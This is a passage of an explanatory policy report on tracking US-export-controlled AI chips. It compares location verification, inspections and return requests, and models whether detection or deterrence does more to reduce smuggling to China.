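# Deterrence versus detection as the main payoff of AI chip tracking

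## What is AI chip tracking, and what is it supposed to achieve?

AI chip tracking means checking, after export, whether AI chips under US export controls are still in the places their export licences allow. AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. Smugglers have moved them there anyway, usually through third countries. Members of Congress want a law requiring tracking of advanced AI chips sold abroad.

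Tracking could reduce smuggling in two ways. It could help authorities find chips that smugglers have diverted or are diverting, which is detection. It could also lead would-be smugglers to decide that smuggling is too costly or risky to attempt, which is deterrence. A tracking scheme that does a lot of one can do very little of the other.

### The controls and the agency behind them

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the export controls. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export high-end AI chips to China. It defines those chips mainly by computing performance, so the rules also apply to chips from Nvidia's competitors. The cutoff has changed several times. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), as of early December 2026 Washington still allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 to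 China case by case, though Nvidia had stopped selling it there. Blackwell, the generation after the H200, remains off limits.

China is the main destination of concern because Washington regards it as its chief rival in AI, and because Chinese companies want far more computing power than domestic chipmakers can supply. In Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the historian Chris Miller judged Blackwell chips still far better than anything China could produce itself. Buyers on China's grey market, where controlled chips are sold outside authorised channels, have paid well above US prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

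Diversion here means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. Renting is a separate problem, because a Chinese company that buys computing time in a Malaysian data centre leaves the chips at their authorised location, and no check on location will flag it. BIS targeted that practice in November 2026 with new rules on remote access. The rules require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* for the trade publication CRN.

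### How a chip gets from Nvidia to a data centre

Few AI chips go straight from their designer to the company that runs them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the most detailed account of the route. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The rest buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they sell mostly to resellers. A great many small resellers operate around the world.

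Legal responsibility weakens along this supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them, though warning signs in a transaction oblige them to inquire. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but the US government has to be able to enforce it abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own authority, while a criminal case needs an indictment and usually an extradition. Smugglers exploit this gap. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

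BIS is poorly equipped to track AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. This is why most tracking proposals assign much of the work to manufacturers, private auditors or the chips themselves.

### Forms of tracking

Tracking covers several quite different techniques:

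- Signals from the chip, usually under the name of location verification. The chip proves its identity to a trusted server at a known place, and the time its answer takes puts a limit on how far away it can be.
- On-site inspections. BIS staff or auditors visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. Visits are effective but labour-intensive, so they suit high-risk exports better than routine ones.
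- Video inspections, either through fixed cameras or with an employee carrying a camera around the building on an auditor's instructions. These cost less than a visit and are easier to stage, all the more so now that AI can generate live video.
- Return requests. BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from China in time.
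- Registries, meaning central records of who holds which chip and where. A registry finds nothing by itself, but an inspector needs some such list to know what ought to be in the room.
- Trackers hidden in shipments. Investigators conceal a device in the packaging or inside a server and follow the goods on the road, when the chips have no power and cannot answer any signal.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, return requests and location verification as highly effective. They rate video as moderately effective and plain document checks as weak, because smugglers can forge documents. These ratings are expert judgements. Return requests and location verification are also new to export control, and BIS does not yet use either to verify exports. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, with continuous signals and an inspection when something looks wrong.

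### The Chip Security Act

The United States had no general chip-tracking requirement in force in early December 2026. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and a bipartisan group matched with a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called on the government to explore location verification.

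The original text of the Chip Security Act, which Avellar and Grunewald still quote, required exported chips to carry "mechanisms that implement location verification". The amended committee text instead requires a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, and it leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, including periodic on-site audits and signals from the chip. Company attestations also qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Act could therefore take full effect without any chip reporting its location.

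The deadlines slipped as well. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal training but quotes the committee text at length, compared the two versions:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering to BIS | 180 days | 1 year |
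| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law on these terms in December 2026, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as around the end of 2030, though Commerce could move faster. The bill also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every covered chip.

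Lawmakers have moved to include the Act in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), along with two other China-focused export-control measures, rather than take it up as a stand-alone law. Congress has passed the NDAA, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Negotiators may have altered the committee's wording.

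The administration's position is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", in an interview covered in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is an argument against barring more sales, but it leaves open whether the White House would object to better enforcement of existing bans.

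### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

In December 2025, while Congress was debating chip tracking, Nvidia announced opt-in software that lets data centre operators monitor the health of their chips. The software can also estimate which country a chip is in from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. It also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but attestation, the cryptographic proof of a chip's identity, works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*.

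Nvidia's monitoring software is becoming less optional. According to a report from early November 2026, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to gain official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists several details Nvidia had not specified, including the start date, the chip models covered and the consequences of refusal. Nvidia can also loosen the requirement whenever it likes, because it is a condition of sale rather than a legal duty.

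The wider industry has opposed the Chip Security Act from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and ask for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

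The industry's argument that chip tracking isn't feasible has weakened since Nvidia began requiring its own customers to use a version of the technology. Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers that time the signals. Those estimates come from IAPS researchers who favour the method, but even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be trivial for a company of Nvidia's size.

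The objection about trust deserves more weight. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to ask whether its chips contained backdoors, and the company worries that foreign customers will view any tracking feature with the same suspicion. Transformer points out that timing a signal requires neither a backdoor nor a remote "kill switch". But customers may not make that distinction, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Honest buyers also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the remote-access rules added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. Rudometkin would still gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get sales approved.

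### Detection and deterrence

Suppose that smugglers plan 100 shipments of AI chips in a year (the numbers are invented). Tracking leads them to abandon 40 and detects 5 of the 60 that go ahead, while the other 55 reach their buyers. If the authorities stop all 5, tracking has blocked 45 shipments, 40 of them through deterrence, but the public record shows only the 5 that were caught.

Anyone who judges the scheme by that record will think it feeble. The record can even look worse when the policy is working better. Suppose penalties rise and smugglers abandon 80 shipments instead of 40. They send the other 20, and the authorities, who still detect one in twelve, catch one or two. Cases have fallen by about two thirds because the higher penalties deterred more smuggling. But cases would also fall if smugglers had learned to fake the signals, so nobody can tell from the number of cases alone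 whether smugglers are giving up or evading detection.

If the people behind 30 of the 40 abandoned shipments switched to untracked chips or another route, tracking has kept only 10 loads from their buyers. This switching, known as displacement, can cancel much of what deterrence seems to achieve. Because no mandate is in force, nobody has yet been able to measure any of these quantities for AI chips.

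How much a government should reveal about its tracking also depends on whether it wants deterrence or detection. Investigators can catch a smuggler with a tracker hidden in a server only if the smuggler does not find it, so those who want cases will say as little as possible. But tracking deters smugglers only if they believe that it exists and might apply to them. A government can partly serve both aims by announcing that it tracks shipments without saying which ones. Rehman objects to the committee text partly on these grounds, because "periodic" audits need not be random, and a company that knows the date can move incriminating hardware, or bring some back, before the auditors arrive.

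If the goal is detection, every chip whose owner fools the system is a miss. Avellar and Grunewald apply a looser test, under which a mechanism that smugglers can evade is still useful if it makes evading the controls more costly. The committee text leans towards a stricter standard, calling for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, though only "to the maximum extent practicable". A location signal that a well-funded data centre operator could fake, but a small reseller could not, might well fall short of that standard and still stop many resellers from smuggling.

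## How does tracking catch a diverted chip, and what is a catch worth?

Location verification lets honest owners prove that their chips are outside China. A diverted chip stands out because its holder cannot offer that proof, though verification rarely shows that the chip is in China. By the time a diverted chip is detected, it is usually beyond the authorities' reach, so a catch is useful mostly for what they can learn from it and for helping them stop further smuggling.

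### How a chip proves where it is

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) made an early case for locating AI chips by timing their replies, and Avellar and Grunewald have since set out how manufacturers could do it through a firmware update. The exchange has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, stored in a protected part of the chip.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
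3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. No other device should hold that key, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and the reply has to travel both ways:

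maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

Suppose a chip is licensed for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives its signed reply after 5 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, a signal covers 500 km in the 2.5 milliseconds available each way, so the chip can be at most 500 km away. The island of Hainan, in China's far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the owner could send signals at the full speed of light, the limit would grow only to 750 km, so the chip is not in China.

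A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is much less informative, because it only places the chip within 4,000 km. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Shenzhen and Shanghai as well as Johor. The chip may have moved, or the network may be slow, since internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. An owner can also delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal travels, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it has moved.

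More landmarks give a more precise location, because each one places the chip within a circle and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes algorithms that then pick the most likely spot. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, the method located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. The best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) relayed by Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Johor from Shanghai, but not to detect that an owner has moved chips to another company's building nearby.

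GPS would be far more precise, but IAPS rejects it because satellite signals rarely penetrate data centres and researchers have shown that about $200 of equipment can fake them.

### Sorting chips into two piles

Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the case for detection in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He said BIS has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas, and that location verification would separate those that smugglers very likely have not touched from those that "warrant further investigation". On this view, the scheme is useful even if it never pinpoints a smuggled chip, because it reduces the number of chips a small agency has to investigate.

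The test's usefulness depends on how many legitimate chips it flags. IAPS experimented with real ping times and found that the strictest version of the test, which assumes signals travel at the full speed of light, might fail to confirm the location of more than half of the chips that really were nearby. If smugglers had diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips (invented figures) and half of the legitimate chips failed the test, it would flag 50,500 chips, of which only about one in fifty had been diverted. If better-placed landmarks cut the failure rate among legitimate chips to 2%, the test would flag about 3,000 chips, a third of them diverted. BIS could work with a list of 3,000, but a list of 50,500 would hardly narrow its search.

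IAPS suggests other ways to narrow the search. Regulators could watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean someone has moved it. They could also group chips by buyer or shipping company, since one silent chip has probably broken down, but two thousand from the same order would be suspicious.

### CSET's verdict on viability and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is the most thorough assessment so far. They judged each tracking method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, all fell short on at least security.

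Mail-in inspections also failed in CSET's assessment, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective. The disagreement is narrower than those ratings suggest, because Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could send in a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number stuck on it. If embassy staff could power up each returned chip and check its secret key, that would remove most of this weakness.

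CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. Feldgoise explained the comparison behind this recommendation to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The scenarios all vary the inputs of a single model, so their number is less impressive than it sounds, but a result with no exceptions is still strong. However, chips detected per dollar doesn't include any smuggling that tracking deters, and Feldgoise called the size of any deterrent effect "unknowable".

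CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Estimates have risen as proposals have become more concrete. In 2024 IAPS estimated that setting up a basic system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald budget the same amount for the firmware alone, plus millions more each year for the landmark servers. The total depends heavily on how many servers the system needs, which CSET puts at 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). None of these estimates includes the cost of investigators to follow up leads.

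CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands, and a BIS-certified third party to run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the servers to the manufacturers, which is how Nvidia's software works today. CSET's approach is better because a manufacturer that reports a large customer for smuggling loses that customer, so it should not be the only one able to see the evidence.

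Despite its recommendations, CSET concludes that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, though it would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further, arguing that tracking would create new security holes. He says it would open a communication path into the part of the chip that protects customers' data, and that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or tamper with the delays.

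Dalton's point about the chip is somewhat overstated, because the protected part is already there to prove the chip's identity remotely, and Nvidia's software already uses it for that. A flaw in new firmware could still affect many chips at once, so outside experts would need to examine it first. The attack on the servers matters more for detection. If the landmark servers go down, chips that haven't been diverted can't prove their location, and many of them will be flagged as suspect.

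### Before the chip is switched on

The main limit on this kind of detection is timing. A chip can answer a challenge only when it has power and a network connection, normally after installation in a data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method would miss any diversion in transit. That gap is serious because the typical smuggler described in the previous section imports chips legally, relabels them and ships them on, so the chips may never run in the country named in their paperwork.

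A chip's failure to reply can be evidence of diversion, but only if a reply was due. That requires a registry of exported chips and a deadline for the first reply, so that a chip that misses the deadline is treated as suspect. Without both, nobody can distinguish a chip on its way to Shenzhen from one waiting for a data centre to be finished. Even with a deadline of, say, 90 days, a smuggler has 90 days to move the chip before the missing reply raises suspicion. Holders can also evade tracking by keeping chips offline permanently or trying to falsify their replies.

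### How many chips an inspector needs to check

Inspections and return requests do not depend on the chip's being online at the time, but they are too expensive to cover every chip. They work by sampling. If a share f of a customer's chips is gone and an inspector picks n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips is gone, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there, and the inspector misses the diversion only if every check lands on one. With 2% of the chips gone and 150 checks, the chance of catching the diversion is about 95%.

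| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 37% | 7 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the customer's fleet. About 150 will do for 5,000 chips or for 100,000, so sampling is practical even for very large buyers. The last row corresponds to a real allegation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were really missing, seven honest random checks would probably have been enough to find at least one missing chip.

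Smugglers may be able to fool the inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the conspirators allegedly replaced the servers they had shipped with dummies bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If 2% of chips are missing and dummies fool the inspector half the time, only 1% of checks will find a missing chip. The chance of at least one catch in 150 checks then falls from 95% to about 78%, and getting back to 95% takes about 300 checks. More checks won't help if the dummies fool the inspector every time.

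Sampling also puts some burden on honest owners. Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little to the ordinary replacement of faulty chips, and cite a US supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. That is true for the very largest owners, but an owner with 10,000 chips that had to send in 150 would be removing 1.5% of its fleet, more than three times the centre's annual replacement rate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could lend out replacement chips in the meantime.

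A failed sample shows that a customer has a problem, but not which chips are gone or how many. Any particular missing chip will probably not be in the sample. Sampling can therefore catch dishonest customers, but recovering individual chips would take a full count and probably cooperation from the country where they ended up.

### What investigators gain from a catch

The first benefit is a lead, because a serial number connects a missing chip to the exporter that shipped it and the companies that handled it afterwards. A photograph of chips on sale in Shenzhen cannot provide that. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses this link between particular devices and the firms responsible for them.

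From there, investigators can look for connected purchases, since the same shell company may have bought from several distributors, and the same freight agent may have served several shell companies. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings to identify three pathways into China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. The study used no signals from chips, and a list of missing serial numbers would give this kind of work a firmer starting point.

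The larger benefit of a catch usually comes from stopping later shipments. BIS, for instance, placed a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the company at the centre of the alleged scheme. A supplier can also drop a suspect customer without waiting for a court. Feldgoise similarly told Tavenner that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion.

A catch prevents more the earlier it comes in a smuggling scheme, and one in the last month prevents almost nothing. The Super Micro indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, or about $250 million a month. At that pace, finding the scheme four months earlier would have kept about $1 billion worth of servers out of China, minus whatever the buyers could have bought from other smugglers.

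The chips already delivered are mostly lost. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so American investigators cannot count on the police there to seize them. For now, investigators also cannot switch the chips off, so a smuggled chip keeps working after BIS learns that it is gone. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip that cannot verify its location, but regards it as a future measure. Representative Foster wanted his 2025 bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technically harder than locating them.

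### How much smuggling there is to find

The case for more detection rests partly on how much smuggling existing methods miss. Epoch AI, a research group, compiled a list of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, drawing on indictments and press investigations. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, with the combined computing capacity of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Almost nine tenths of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

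Epoch AI used simulations to estimate the total diverted to China in two ways. One started from the documented diversions and scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases, giving a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle, giving 700,000. The combined median is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI.

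CNAS estimated that a median of 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers, and front companies that set up as real cloud providers and order in bulk. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips. Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, so the two similar figures support each other less than they would if they were independent.

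The true detection rate for smuggled AI chips is unknown. Feldgoise compared the problem to an iceberg, where it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% lies under water. Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to scale up the documented cases, and it chose a range from 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, guided by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It would therefore be circular to divide 282,000 by 660,000 and conclude that investigators and journalists have found about 43% of the smuggling.

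If ordinary investigation eventually uncovers close to 80% of smuggling, tracking would mainly uncover it sooner. If the rate is closer to 10%, tracking could expose networks that nobody suspects. So far, the evidence that tracking would speed up detection is stronger than the evidence that it would reveal hidden networks. Prosecutors and reporters documented diversions on an enormous scale without any tracking mandate, but only after the chips were gone. The Super Micro indictment came in 2026, at least seven months after the shipments of April and May 2025.

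Some of that delay is only in making the case public. Epoch AI points to a long gap between BIS's hold on the Super Micro shipments and the indictment that revealed the case, so the authorities were acting well before outsiders knew. Location checks could shorten the time between a diversion and the first suspicion, but they would do little to shorten the months prosecutors then need to build a case.

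Tracking would also provide a rough upper limit on the number of covered chips that have been smuggled, which nobody has today. If every covered chip had to prove its location by a fixed date, the number that failed would be that limit, provided that few owners had faked their replies. Broken and forgotten chips would inflate the count, but because it is based on actual chips, it would still be a better guide to undetected smuggling than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

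## How could tracking stop smuggling that it never catches?

Tracking can stop a shipment that nobody ever investigates if the would-be smuggler expects to lose more than they gain and decides not to send it. In the standard economic model of crime, that decision depends on how much smugglers stand to gain, how much they stand to lose, and how likely they think they are to be caught. The model implies that a tracking scheme that deters nearly everyone at one grey-market price for servers could deter hardly anyone at a higher price.

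### The economic model of crime

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, criminals don't need unusual motives, because they simply face different costs and benefits from other people. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

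expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence and f is the punishment expressed in money. U is the offender's utility function, which describes how much a given sum is worth to them. For a risk-neutral offender, who values every dollar equally, the formula reduces to Y − pf, the income minus the average penalty.

The model can cover prison because it expresses punishment in money. Becker counts a sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom, so a two-year sentence costs a well-paid executive more than it costs a casual worker.

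A government can deter an offence by raising either the probability of being caught (p) or the penalty (f). If offenders are neutral about risk, doubling one deters as much as doubling the other, and Becker showed that raising the penalty is then cheaper, because catching more people takes more police and courts. Taken literally, this is an argument against chip tracking, because the United States could save the expense and impose enormous penalties on the few smugglers it catches.

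### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime points the other way. *Deterrence*, a 2013 review for economists by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found that studies consistently show police presence deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect. Nagin's later book chapter with the same main title describes some of the best studies. In Florida, for example, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, yet researchers found almost no drop in offending at that age.

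The chapter also points out that punishment follows only if the authorities catch an offender, prosecute, win a conviction and impose a sentence, and that each step has its own probability. Nearly all the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime concerns the first step. So the likelihood of getting caught deters people, though getting caught must also have unpleasant consequences. In one randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail.

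Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by saying that offenders must enjoy risk. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, gives the simpler explanation that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. This probably fits chip smugglers less well, since they set up companies and prepare export paperwork, and many will know roughly what the penalties are.

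Another reason for caution in applying these findings to chips is that most of the evidence concerns street crime. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud much less, and smuggling through shell companies is closer to fraud. Nagin also argues that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence convinces people that a crime will not succeed. Evidence that arrests after a crime deter other offenders is limited. An inspection that can stop a shipment resembles a sentinel, but a location check that fails after the chip has reached China is more like a later arrest, so Nagin's findings give less reason to expect it to deter smugglers.

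### When smuggling one server pays

Suppose a smuggler buys a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips for C, to sell in China for P. The authorities catch the smuggler with probability p and impose a penalty equivalent to a fine of F. The smuggler's expected profit depends on whether the authorities catch them before or after the buyer pays.

If they seize the server before payment, the smuggler loses the purchase cost and pays the penalty. The expected profit is (1 − p)P − C − pF, which is positive as long as

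p < (P − C) ÷ (P + F)

A chip that reports its location only once someone switches it on will usually give the smuggler away after delivery. The smuggler then has the buyer's money and loses only the penalty, so the expected profit is P − C − pF. This is Becker's Y − pf, with P − C as the income. Smuggling pays as long as

p < (P − C) ÷ F

The table uses an assumed penalty of $5 million per server, which covers fines, lost freedom and lost business. The prices are approximate. The November 2026 price is based on sellers' quotes, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports quotes as high as $3.4 million.

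| Date | Purchase cost (C) | Sale price (P) | Smuggling pays below this risk, if seizure comes before payment | Smuggling pays below this risk, if the catch comes after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $585,000 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 7.5% | 9% |
| November 2026 | $550,000 | $3 million | 31% | 49% |

In late 2025, a smuggler who expected to lose one server in 50 would have lost money on average. By November 2026, the same smuggler could have expected to lose one in four and still made about $450,000 per server.

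The seizure formula also gives a reason to prefer a higher chance of seizure to a larger penalty, even if smugglers don't enjoy risk. At November prices and a 20% chance of seizure, the expected profit is $850,000. Doubling the penalty to $10 million changes that to an expected loss of $150,000. Doubling the chance of seizure to 40% instead makes the expected loss $750,000, because the smuggler also loses more servers. This advantage disappears if the smuggler is caught after delivery, when doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

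The example leaves out many of a smuggler's costs, including freight, false paperwork, bribes, dummy servers for inspectors, interest on money tied up in stock, and buyers who fail to pay. Each cost lowers the risk a smuggler will accept. So does risk aversion, since someone who could be ruined by one bad shipment will want to do better than break even on average.

Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, derived a limit of the same form that also includes the minimum profit an offender would accept, which depends partly on what they could earn legally, and the chance that the authorities punish an offender they have caught. If a smuggler at April 2026 prices wants at least $200,000 per server, the after-delivery limit falls from 9% to 5%. If the authorities also punish only half of those they catch, it rises to 10%.

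Their model also shows why a modest increase in risk can fail to deter anyone. If tracking raised the chance of seizure from 2% to 6% at April prices, every shipment in the example would remain profitable, and the authorities would only catch more smugglers. Real smugglers differ in their costs and tolerance for risk, so a few would probably give up. But most of the deterrence comes when the risk becomes too high for a large group of them at once.

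### How scarcity weakens deterrence

Between late 2025 and November 2026, the risk a smuggler could profitably accept rose about twentyfold if the server is seized before the buyer pays, and almost thirtyfold if the smuggler is caught after delivery. Smugglers could accept more risk because buyers in China were offering much more for each server, while the purchase cost hardly changed.

Enforcement can push prices up. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, linked a June price jump to a crackdown and a customs freeze. Servers with A100 chips, by then five years old, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. When a smuggler gives up, the supply of chips shrinks a little, which makes the trade more attractive to those who remain.

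The seizure formula can be turned round to find the price at which smuggling starts to pay again:

P = (C + pF) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose servers sell for $1 million and tracking raises the chance of seizure to 20%. If the servers cost $550,000 to buy and the penalty is $5 million, smuggling loses money on average, so smugglers stop supplying them and buyers start to outbid each other. Smuggling breaks even again once the price reaches about $1.94 million, or $1.55 million if smugglers are caught only after they have delivered the servers and been paid.

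This doesn't cancel the whole effect, because some buyers who would have paid $1 million will not pay $1.94 million. Tracking works rather like a tax on smuggling, and how much it reduces smuggling depends on how many buyers drop out at the higher price. If Chinese companies want the chips badly enough, few will drop out, and tracking will mainly make smuggled servers more expensive.

### Who has something to lose

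In practice, several parties share the profit and the penalty that the example has so far assigned to a single smuggler. A penalty that would ruin one of them may not matter to another.

A shell company that imports chips and then disappears has almost nothing for a court to take. If its owners are also beyond the reach of US law, the penalty F is close to zero. However likely they are to be caught after delivery, they then lose only future business. Seizure still hurts them because they lose the server. With no penalty, the seizure limit becomes (P − C) ÷ P, which is 15% at late-2025 prices, 45% at April prices and 82% at November prices.

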